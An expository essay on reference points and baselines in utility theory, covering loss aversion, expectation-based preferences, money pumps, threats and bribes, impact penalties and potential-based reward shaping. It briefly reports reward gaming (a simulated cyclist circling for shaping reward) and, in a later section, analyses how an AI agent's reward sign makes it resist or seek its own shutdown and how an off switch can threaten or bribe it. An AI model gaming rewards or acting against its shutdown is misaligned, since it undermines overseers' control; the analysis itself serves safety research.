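# Reference points and baselines in an agent's utility, and how they affect exploitation

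## Utility measured from a fixed scale, a status quo or an expectation

In decision theory and economics, utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the textbook version, utility is measured on a fixed scale, so an outcome of 105 units has the same utility for an agent that had 100 yesterday as for one that had 200. Utility that depends only on the outcome is called absolute utility.

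Many theories instead measure utility from a reference point, which is the outcome, or distribution of outcomes, from which an agent counts gains and losses. Gain-loss utility depends on the difference between an outcome and that point. A baseline is the state or course of events with which the agent or someone else compares the agent's results.

Suppose an agent starts the month with 100 units of money, and its plans lead it to expect 120 by the end. It would have 110 if it did nothing all month, and 60 if talks to renew its main contract failed. The talks succeed, and it ends with 105. On an absolute scale, 105 is better than 104 and worse than 106, but it is neither a gain nor a loss. Measured from the 100 the agent started with, it is a gain of 5. Measured from the 120 it expected, it is a loss of 15. It is a loss of 5 compared with doing nothing, and a gain of 45 compared with the talks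 failing.

Theories with a reference point usually add loss aversion, which gives a loss more weight than an equal gain. The extra weight is written λ (lambda), and λ = 1 means no loss aversion. The simplest gain-loss function consists of two straight lines that meet at the reference point r:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x - r & \text{if } x \ge r \\ \lambda\,(x - r) & \text{if } x < r \end{cases}$$

With λ = 2, a common round figure for people, the same 105 units come out as follows.

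| Reference point | r | Difference | Gain-loss utility of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings at the start | 100 | +5 | 5 |
| Expectation | 120 | −15 | −30 |
| Result of doing nothing | 110 | −5 | −10 |
| Result if the talks fail | 60 | +45 | 45 |

Loss aversion affects choices once there is risk. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) discuss a bet of $20 on a fair coin. An agent that measures utility by total wealth and values each dollar equally is indifferent to the bet. An agent that measures utility from its present wealth and weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) has an even chance of +20 or −40. The average is −10, so it declines.

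The reference point can itself be uncertain. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) consider someone who expected a gamble between $0 and $100 and receives $50. The person compares the $50 with both possible outcomes, so it counts as a gain of 50 relative to $0 and a loss of 50 relative to $100. If the odds were even and losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), the total is half of 50 plus half of −100, or −25, even though $50 is the average of what the person expected.

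### Three reasons for using a reference

Psychologists and economists first used reference points to describe how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people facing risk value changes in wealth rather than final wealth, and most later work builds on theirs. Researchers disagree about which reference point people use. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, give the example of a man who buys a newspaper every morning. As he walks up to the news-stand, his status quo could be having no paper, which is what he currently holds, or having one, which is what he is used to. Kőszegi and Rabin instead use expectations as the reference point. On their account, a salary of $50,000 registers as a loss to an employee who expected $60,000, even if it is far more than the employee has now. All of these proposals are judged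 by whether they predict behaviour, and none recommends that people value outcomes this way.

Computer scientists use baselines to keep a machine from disrupting other things as it does its task, because they cannot list in advance everything it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the world in which the agent did nothing. With the right weight, the penalty deters a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but still lets it break eggs to make an omelette. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that for this approach the agent needs a default world to compare with, a measure of difference, and a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

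Some of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues consider penalise a change in either direction, unlike a utility based on gains and losses. Applied to the units in the example, such a measure would penalise the agent as much for ending with 115 as for ending with 105, since both are 5 away from 110. Other designs penalise only harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines utility as the outcome minus a weighted rate of harm relative to a reference action, so surgery on an early-stage patient can have lower utility than a less invasive treatment even when the surgery has the better expected outcome.

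Formal definitions of harm do not settle the contentious choice of which reference to use. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires the practitioner to supply the default action, much as a medical researcher has to decide which treatment to compare a new drug with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern count an outcome as harm only if its utility falls below a default, which they also take as given.

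In bargaining, the reference point is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the negotiation fails (60 in the example). It affects which deals the agent can refuse without ending up worse off, so both sides have a reason to argue about it. In the post *extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong imagines two people bargaining over food and water who will both die if they reach no agreement. The default could be death for both, although neither would ever let that happen, or it could be the minimum trade that keeps both alive. The size of each side's "gain" from the deal depends on which default is used.

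These purposes can call for different reference points, so an argument for a reference point in one setting may fail in another. An employee's disappointment may well depend on what they expected, but that doesn't mean a machine should count outcomes below its own forecast as losses, particularly if other people can influence the forecast.

### Four ways to exploit an agent

An outsider exploits an agent by profiting from the form of the agent's preferences in a way that leaves the agent worse off by some stated standard. This excludes ordinary swindles. A dealer who sells a forged painting profits from what the buyer does not know, and any buyer could fall for it. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explicitly requires that the exploiter have no information that the agent lacks, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality.

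One way to exploit an agent is to offer it a series of trades that drains its resources. The best-known kind is the money pump, in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up where it began with less money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, it swaps A for C and then C for B. It then pays a small sum to swap B for A, which it had at the start.

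A reference point can lead to a drain without any such circle. Munro and Sugden consider an agent that values only changes from its current holdings, and whose reference point moves with those holdings. If it accepts a trade once, it will keep accepting the same trade until it has nothing left to give. For example, suppose an agent has 100 left gloves and 100 right gloves, and values gaining a right glove at +12 and losing a left glove at −10. Each one-for-one swap is worth +2 to it, which leaves room for a fee. After 100 swaps it has 200 right gloves and no pair. Unlike an agent that values its total stock, it doesn't respond to left gloves becoming scarce, because losing one counts the same whether it has a hundred left or one.

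An outsider may also profit by controlling the agent's expectations or its baseline. Kőszegi and Rabin show that a shopper will pay more for a pair of shoes if she thought she would probably buy them, because going home without them then feels like a loss. With the numbers used above, an agent that expects 105 treats another 15 units as a gain worth 15. If someone has credibly promised it 120, going without those 15 units is a loss that weighs 30. A seller who makes the promise before naming the fee can therefore charge twice as much, provided the agent weighs the fee the same way in both cases.

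*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concerns charges for the side effects of an AI agent's actions, with each action compared to a default. The contract fixes the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it after seeing the charge would pick whichever one made the difference smallest. In the paper's example, an operator could erase a shortfall of 5 by declaring that doing nothing would have produced 105 rather than 110. Negotiators attempt something similar when they present what would otherwise be a threat as the default. In one of Armstrong's examples, an envoy says he regrets that he may be unable to control the army once it arrives.

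Threats and bribes are both defined relative to a baseline. A threat is a conditional plan to make the target worse off than a stated baseline unless it complies, and a bribe is a conditional plan to make the target better off than a stated baseline if it complies. By this definition an ordinary wage offer is a bribe, so the word alone doesn't imply blame. Suppose the other party in the contract talks offers the agent terms that leave it with 105 and says it will walk away if the agent refuses, leaving the agent with 60. Relative to the disagreement point of 60, this is purely a bribe, because refusal leaves the agent at the baseline and acceptance leaves it 45 above. Relative to 110 or 120, it is purely a threat, because refusal leaves the agent far below the baseline and even acceptance leaves it short. Relative to the 100 the agent started with, it is both, because refusal leaves the agent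 40 below the baseline and acceptance leaves it 5 above.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in distinguishing threats from offers. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener recounts Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the normal course of events, which Nozick calls the statistical baseline, but a threat when compared with the course of events that morality requires. Nozick decided such cases by using whichever course the recipient would prefer as the baseline. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. Kiener reports that critics have attacked both this reliance on the recipient's preference and the way Nozick drew the two baselines.

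An agent with absolute utility still has the problem, because it also accepts 105 when the alternative is 60, whatever anyone calls the proposal. A reference point can change how much the agent will give up to avoid the bad outcome, and whether an outsider can change that amount by moving the reference point.

### Worse off by what standard?

The definition of exploitation requires that the agent end up worse off "by some stated standard". For reference-dependent agents, the agent's own utility often fails as that standard, because it can register a gain when the agent has lost. The agent with the gloves approved of all 100 swaps and, by its own count, gained 200 before fees. Lowering an agent's expectations has a similar effect. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the same outcome yields more utility when the reference point is lower. An agent that starts with 100 units, comes to expect 60 and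 ends up with 80 will record a gain of 20, even though it has lost 20.

Money is the easiest alternative to apply. The victim of Gustafsson's pump ends up back where it started but with less money, so we can see that something went wrong without knowing what else it values. For agents that make forecasts, *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) quantifies the loss. If a forecaster's valuation of a payoff today differs from the valuation it expects to hold after learning more, an outsider can offer it contracts that each look fair at the time but together lose money for certain. When the largest gap between the probabilities that the two underlying distributions give to any one event is 0.25, the outsider can extract at most a fifth of the forecaster's wealth under the paper's betting rules. But money is a poor standard when the agent has bought something. Someone who pays for a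 holiday also comes home with less money, but that doesn't mean they were exploited.

Kőszegi and Rabin's model divides utility into consumption utility, the ordinary value of what a person has, and gain-loss utility, which comes from comparing it with the reference point. Suppose two employees each earn $50,000, and one of them expected $60,000. They have the same consumption utility, but the disappointed one has lower total utility. Someone who measures welfare by total utility must then say that a false promise of a raise does harm even if nobody profits from it. Someone who regards the disappointment as a kind of error will disagree. I doubt that economics alone can show which view is right about people.

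Munro and Sugden offer a subtler standard, a long-run preference built from how the agent would rank small trades at each point if it were already used to being there. This discounts the agent's temporary attachment to whatever it currently holds. But they can guarantee that such a preference exists only if the agent never trades in a cycle. A money pump relies on such a cycle, so the guarantee is missing in the cases where one would want to use this standard to say that the pump left the agent worse off.

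When the agent works for someone, its principal, the standard can come from outside the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the baseline value as the value that results if no agent is deployed, measured by the designer's preferences, and counts anything below it as detrimental. This resembles the do-nothing baseline of an impact penalty, but it is used to judge results and is not subtracted from the agent's reward. By this standard the 105 units are a failure, since the principal would have had 110 without the agent.

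An outcome can fall below the baseline without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad a failure is, Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is roughly what the world would be worth if its course had nothing to do with human preferences. If the orthogonal value were 10 in the example, where the baseline is 110, a result of 105 would be only 5 of the 100 units below the baseline, a setback but far from a catastrophe.

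An outside standard also explains how a bribed agent can be exploited. A purchasing agent that takes 5 units to sign a contract costing its principal 50 gains by its own utility. It has been exploited only if the outcome is measured by the principal's utility.

When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the principal's standard seems the right one for judging whether exploitation took place. Which standard to use for people is an open question. In either case, the standard should not move with the agent's reference point, because an outsider who shifts the reference point would then also change the judgment.

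This suggests an order of work for someone choosing or judging a definition of utility. The first step is to check whether the baseline changes any choice. Since 105 beats 104 from every reference point in the table, an agent that faces only comparisons like that one doesn't need a baseline. If the baseline does matter, the next step is to choose one that suits the agent's purpose. The third is to test the agent with draining trades, manipulated expectations, threats and bribes, using a standard set in advance. The last is to check whether the agent would keep the baseline if it could change it, because we learn little from testing a baseline that the agent will later rewrite.

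## Checking whether a baseline changes any choice

Many baselines have no effect on what an agent does. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet four axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function U. The preferences fix U only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so V = aU + b describes the agent equally well for any positive a and any b. Subtracting a fixed baseline r is the case where a = 1 and b = −r.

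The proof takes two lines. Let L be a gamble that gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and let M be any other gamble:

$$E[V(L)] = \sum_i p_i\,\bigl(a\,U(x_i) + b\bigr) = a\,E[U(L)] + b$$

$$E[V(L)] - E[V(M)] = a\,\bigl(E[U(L)] - E[U(M)]\bigr)$$

The first line holds because the probabilities sum to 1. In the second line, b cancels, and multiplying by a positive a does not change the sign of the difference.

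Suppose the agent from the contract talks can choose between 105 units for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of 120 and a 30% chance of 80. If its utility is simply the number of units, the gamble is worth 108 on average, 3 more than the certain option. If its utility is instead the number of units minus the 110 it would get by doing nothing, the certain option is worth −5 and the gamble −2 on average, so the gamble is still better by 3.

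The same holds when the baseline is uncertain. Suppose doing nothing would yield 130 in a good market and 90 in a bad one, each equally likely, and the agent can't influence the market. Subtracting the do-nothing result lowers the average of every option by 110. An agent rewarded for its improvement over doing nothing therefore makes the same choices as one rewarded for the outcome itself. A designer who wants the baseline to make the agent more cautious needs to do something other than subtract it.

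A baseline can affect an agent's choices if utility bends or kinks at it, if it changes with the agent's actions or beliefs, if the agent compares it with a zero set from outside (such as the end of an episode), or if other parties use it as the starting point for bargaining or threats.

### A bend or kink at the baseline

With λ = 2, the choice between the certain 105 and the gamble depends on the reference point.

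| Reference point | 105 for certain | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (absolute utility) | 105 | 108 | Gamble |
| 60 | 45 | 48 | Gamble |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | Certain 105 |
| 110 | −10 | −11 | Certain 105 |
| 120 | −30 | −24 | Gamble |

The kink has no effect when the reference point is 60, so that every outcome is a gain, or 120, so that no outcome is. In both cases all the outcomes lie on one straight line, so the two-line proof applies. The agent prefers the certain 105 only when its reference point is between 90 and about 111, so anyone who can move the reference point past either limit can reverse the choice.

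With diminishing sensitivity, moving the reference point can change the agent's choice even when every outcome remains a gain. If the agent values a gain at its square root, it prefers the gamble to the certain 105 when the reference point is 60 (6.76 against 6.71), but prefers the certain 105 when the reference point is 70 (5.92 against 5.90).

If the reference point stays at 100 whatever the agent holds or expects, the agent still has absolute utility by the definition used here, and its utility function has a kink at 100. The kink makes the agent more cautious around 100 than one with a straight-line utility function, but outsiders can't move its reference point.

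### A baseline that moves

Some agents update their baseline repeatedly, for instance by comparing each result with what they held just before. If they score each result as a plain difference from the baseline, the intermediate baselines cancel in the sum. An agent whose holdings go from 100 to 120, then 90, then 105 records +20, −30 and +15, which sum to +5, the same as if it had gone straight from 100 to 105. If losses count double (λ = 2), the same path scores 20 − 60 + 15 = −25, while the direct path still scores +5, so the agent prefers the direct path even though both end at 105.

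Researchers have worked out when this kind of cancellation holds in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The agent usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Designers often add extra rewards to guide the agent towards its goal, which is called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which this went wrong. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

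In Klassen's small numerical example, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can get more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to the next state s′ adds

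$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In effect, the agent collects the potential of each state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. In Klassen's example, a step back now costs an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2, as it did before the designer intervened. Over N steps, every potential except the first and last cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

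If the process never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state and is therefore the same for every policy (a rule for choosing actions).

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can go from A to the end state Z through either B or C. The potentials are 5 for A, 20 for B, 1 for C and 0 for Z. The move from A to B adds 18 − 5 = 13, and the move from B to Z subtracts 20, which discounting reduces to 18, so the total is −5. The two moves through C add −4.1 and −0.9, which also total −5. The designer has made B look far more attractive at the first step without changing which route is best.

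Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling the rewards, any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore has to know something about the environment to be sure the best policy stays the same.

The potentials don't have to be accurate, or even constant. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), they can keep improving throughout training without biasing the agent towards a worse policy. But the amount the agent loses on leaving a state must match the amount it gained on entering. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the two amounts no longer cancel if a system recalculates one with a later potential and leaves the other unchanged. Suppose an agent gains 20 on entering a state, someone lowers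 the potential to 12, and the agent loses only 12 when it leaves. It keeps 8, and if this happens on only one route, it has a reason to take that route. Bahrpeyma also warns that when the potential depends on the agent's own estimates or current policy, the guarantee no longer follows for the original task. A baseline made from the agent's beliefs therefore needs a separate check.

A baseline that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change how an agent behaves while it learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's starting estimates of how good each action is. Those estimates can greatly affect learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents to cross a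 25-by-25 grid. Agents with starting estimates of 0 improved quickly, while those that started from 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

A penalty that is subtracted at every step and never added back does not cancel. Suppose two routes lead to the same end state, which matches the baseline. The first earns 10 and passes through one state at a distance of 6 from the baseline. The second earns 7 and passes through two states, each at a distance of 1. If the utility function subtracts the distance at every step, the routes are worth 4 and 5, and the agent takes the second. If it subtracts only increases in distance and adds back decreases, the penalties cancel (leaving discounting aside), the routes are worth 10 and 7, and the agent takes the first. Naiff and Goel describe an impact penalty of this second kind, in which the total depends only on how far the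 final state is from the baseline. A designer who wants to discourage temporary disruption would need the first kind.

### An ending that counts as zero

The cancellation leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N), the discounted potential of the last state. This term vanishes in an endless process, but it can change the best policy in a task that ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the end state with no reward. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including runs they cut off after a fixed number of steps. The last step then takes back the shaping reward the agent has collected.

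Adding a constant to every reward can cause the same trouble, because longer runs gain more and the agent may control how long a run lasts. For example, adding 1 to each step's reward adds 3 to a run of 3 steps and 10 to a run of 10. This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern, who add their constant once, to the utility of a whole outcome.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) examined what this means for an agent that someone might shut down. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run exactly, and a simpler agent that already knows its environment. In these agents' models, the probabilities of all possible next observations can sum to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes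 no further action. They prove that the agent then acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though its designers never specified that reward.

How the agent treats its own death then depends on the sign of the other rewards. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as some alternative is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

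Suppose two agents each have 10 steps left, with no discounting. One gets +1 a step and the other −1.

| Reward per step | Value of continuing | Value of ending now | Effect of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 0 | Loss of 10 |
| −1 | −10 | 0 | Gain of 10 |

Suppose the baseline is that the episode runs for its 10 remaining steps. An outsider who controls the off switch can then use it to influence both agents. The outsider can threaten the agent that gets +1 per step by planning to end the episode unless it complies, and the agent would give up almost 10 to prevent that. The outsider can bribe the agent that gets −1 per step by offering to end the episode if it complies, and this agent would give up almost 10 to make that happen. The two agents may have the same task and abilities, and differ only by a constant of 2 per step.

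Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk. Such an agent would also be open to the bribe just described.

A designer can avoid the effect by giving the end state an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others. The formula for potentials gives the right amount. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −10. Since the end state must have a potential of zero, the shift must add 0 − (−10) = 10 to the final step instead of the usual 1. An endless series of +1 rewards is also worth 10 at this discount rate, so the shift gives the agent no reason to prolong the run or cut it short.

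The zero also depends on how one interprets the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reading it as ignorance about what comes next is just as natural, and they consider other ways of assigning utility to histories that break off.

Tests of such an agent should include an explicit choice to end the run, because its ordinary behaviour may not reveal how it values ending. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero on the path it takes, whatever the true risk, because it learns only from steps it has survived. Suppose the true risk is 10% a step, and the agent starts by giving equal probability to that risk and to no risk. After surviving 10 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 26%. It may still believe that some action it has never tried would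 be fatal.

### Other parties who use the baseline

A baseline that doesn't change how an agent ranks outcomes can still affect what the agent gets if someone else acts on that baseline. Suppose the agent and its client have 200 units to divide, and agree to split equally whatever is left after each has received its disagreement point. With disagreement points of 60 for the agent and 40 for the client, 100 units are left, and the agent gets 110 in total. If it can raise its disagreement point to 80, it gets 120. Its ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, since it always prefers more units to fewer.

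Relabelling the scale doesn't change the split. If the agent subtracts 60 from all its utilities, including the utility of disagreement, its gain from each possible deal stays the same. The baseline matters when the other side responds to it. The same is true of threats, where loss aversion can also raise the amount an agent will pay.

### A short checklist

A designer can drop a baseline that passes all four of these checks, because it changes neither the agent's choices nor anyone else's:

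1. Move the baseline up and down by 10 and work out each choice again, including choices between a gamble and a certain outcome.
2. Add up the gains and losses, before discounting, on a path that brings the agent back to where it started. The total should be zero.
3. Add 1 to the reward for every step and compare a short run with a long one. If the preferred run changes, give the ending an explicit value.
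4. Find out who else can see or move the baseline, and whether they would offer, demand or threaten anything different if it were 10 higher.

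## Choosing a reference point: present holdings, past holdings or expectations

An agent with a reference point has no definite preferences until its designer adds a rule for setting that point. Theories of human choice that use reference points need such a rule too. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, proves that a theory with a free reference point can fit any pattern of choices. For example, suppose an option has a utility of 1 when it is the reference point and 0 otherwise, and the reference point is always whatever the person chose. Any choice then maximizes the person's utility, so the theory predicts nothing.

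### Customary wealth and present holdings

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz measured gains and losses from a person's customary wealth, which usually equals present wealth but can differ from it after a recent windfall. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) quotes his admission that he had no formula for customary wealth when the two differ.

A designer who wants a reference of this kind has to supply the formula. A simple one moves the reference r a fraction α of the way towards present holdings x in each period:

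$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \alpha\,(x_t - r_t)$$

Suppose an agent's holdings jump from 100 to 120 and stay there. With α = 0.25 a month, its reference point is 105 after one month, 108.75 after two and about 111.6 after three. With α = 0 the reference point stays at 100, and with α = 1 it reaches 120 after one month.

Kahneman and Tversky usually took present holdings as the reference in their 1979 theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised that theory and fitted numbers to it. If x is now the change from the reference point, its value is

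$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A gain of 20 is worth 14.0 and a loss of 20 is worth −31.4. The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity, so a gain of 10 is worth 7.6, more than half of 14.0. Economists still use 2.25 as the standard value of λ, although it rests on little evidence. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that it is the median for 25 graduate students whose choices did not affect their pay.

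Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people respond more to a change from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, than to a change from 30% to 40%. Baillon and colleagues use a formula with this shape that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed:

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

With γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. With γ = 0.65, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.18, a 50% chance 0.45 and a 90% chance 0.79.

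Weighting each outcome separately can make an agent prefer an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. The 1992 version avoids this by ranking the outcomes first. The weight of a gain is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing strictly better). Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst outcome. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die, wins the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays that number if it is odd. Each prize has a probability of 0.17. With γ = 0.65, the $6 prize gets a weight of 0.23, while the $4 and $2 prizes get about 0.11 each.

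These pieces apply to the earlier choice between 105 units for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of 120 and a 30% chance of 80. From a reference point of 100, the certain option is worth 4.1. The gamble is worth about 0.35 with plain probabilities and about −1.8 with decision weights of 0.600 and 0.324. Decision weights can therefore make an acceptable gamble unacceptable without changing the reference point.

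### Several goods at once

In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman extended the theory to riskless choices between bundles of goods. Their three conditions, which Munro and Sugden restate, describe what happens when the reference level of one good rises and the others stay the same. Suppose someone is choosing between a job with 10 days of holiday and a lower-paid job with 20 days. The value function above gives the following figures.

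| Reference level (days) | Value of 10 days | Value of 20 days | Advantage of the longer holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 20 | −17.1 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 30 | −31.4 | −17.1 | 14.3 |

Loss aversion means that raising the reference from 10 to 20 favours the longer holiday, because the shorter one changes from neutral to a loss. Diminishing sensitivity in gains means that raising it from 0 to 10 does not favour the shorter holiday, and diminishing sensitivity in losses means that raising it from 20 to 30 does not favour the longer one. If the extra pay is worth 10, the person takes the better-paid job when the reference is 0 or 10, and the job with the longer holiday when it is 20 or 30.

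Munro and Sugden observe that diminishing sensitivity in losses explains none of the behaviour that the theory was built to explain, and that it lets preferences run in circles. They also criticise the practice, followed in the table, of valuing each good separately and adding up the results:

$$u(x, r) = \sum_i v_i(x_i - r_i)$$

A person might be reluctant to give up chocolate for cola but happy to swap one brand of chocolate for another. The formula cannot produce that pattern, because it assigns the same loss to giving up the chocolate bar in both cases.

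### Expectations

If the reference point is present holdings, every shopper experiences any payment as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin find this implausible, because most buyers set out intending to spend. Their model uses recent expectations as the reference point instead, and they build it in three steps.

They begin by adding gain-loss utility to an outcome's ordinary value, its consumption utility m:

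$$u(c\,|\,r) = m(c) + \mu\bigl(m(c) - m(r)\bigr)$$

The simplest μ leaves gains unchanged and multiplies losses by λ. People apply μ to each good separately, so a shopper can feel a loss of money and a gain of shoes at the same time.

The next step allows for uncertainty. If the person expects outcome $r_j$ with probability $q_j$ and now faces outcome $c_i$ with probability $p_i$, the model compares every possible outcome with every expected one:

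$$U = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, u(c_i\,|\,r_j)$$

Finally, Kőszegi and Rabin restrict the person's expectations to a personal equilibrium, which is a plan that the person will want to carry out once they expect to. Suppose that a pair of shoes has a consumption utility of 100 and a price of p, and that λ = 2.

| | Buys the shoes | Goes home without them |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy | 100 − p | p − 200 |
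| Expected not to buy | 200 − 3p | 0 |

The entry p − 200 combines the loss of the shoes, which weighs 200, with the gain of the money not spent. The first row shows that a shopper who expects to buy will do so at any price up to 150. The second row shows that one who expects not to buy will not buy at any price above about 67. Between those prices either expectation is self-fulfilling, so at 120 a shopper may buy shoes worth 100 to her merely because she expected to.

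Kőszegi and Rabin narrow the range by assuming that people choose the "preferred personal equilibrium", the best of the plans they would carry out. The shopper then buys only if the price is 100 or less.

This refinement does not make the reference point immune to outside influence. Freeman gives an example with λ = 3 and three options:

- $1,000 for certain
- gamble A, an even chance of $2,900 or nothing
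- gamble B, a 50% chance of nothing, 25% of $2,000 and 25% of $4,100

When only the $1,000 and gamble A are available, a person could carry out a plan to take either one. If they expect the $1,000, they value it at 1,000 and a switch to A at 900, so they take the $1,000. If they expect A, they value it at 0 and a switch to the $1,000 at −1,350, so they take A. They prefer the plan to take the $1,000 because 1,000 is more than 0. Once B is available, a person who expects the $1,000 values a switch to B at 1,050, so they would switch and can't carry out that plan. The remaining plans are A, worth 0, and B, worth −262.5, so adding B moves the person from a sure $1,000 to gamble A, even though they don't choose B.

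In 2007 Kőszegi and Rabin added a variant for decisions made long before their results arrive, such as buying insurance. Expectations have time to adjust to the decision, so each option serves as its own reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin call the best option by this measure a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium.

The two versions can imply different choices even for a free lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 100 or nothing. If the choice resets expectations, the ticket is worth 50 in consumption utility, plus 25 for the possible gain and minus 25λ for the possible loss, or 75 − 25λ in total. With λ = 2 that is 25, and the agent accepts. With λ = 4 it is −25, and the agent turns down the ticket even though it can't lose money by accepting. This defect, which Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) mention in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, appears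 whenever λ exceeds 3. If expectations are instead fixed before the choice, an agent with λ = 4 that expects nothing values the ticket at 100 and takes it. Leaving consumption utility out of the first version would make the problem worse, since the ticket would then be worth 25 − 25λ, which is negative for any loss-averse agent.

### Which reference point do people use?

In a 1989 experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later offered them a swap. Those given mugs and those given chocolate both tended to keep what they had. Munro and Sugden take this as a sign that a few minutes of ownership can shift the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that nearly all such evidence fits equally well with expectations being the reference point, because people who receive a mug expect to keep it.

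To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to change what people expect without changing what they hold. Early experiments that did this, in 2011 and 2012, supported the expectations explanation, but several later ones found weak or contrary effects. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suspected that the earlier designs were flawed because they treated everyone as loss-averse. Gain-seeking people, who give gains more weight than losses (λ < 1), should respond to changed expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so the two groups' responses can cancel out in the average.

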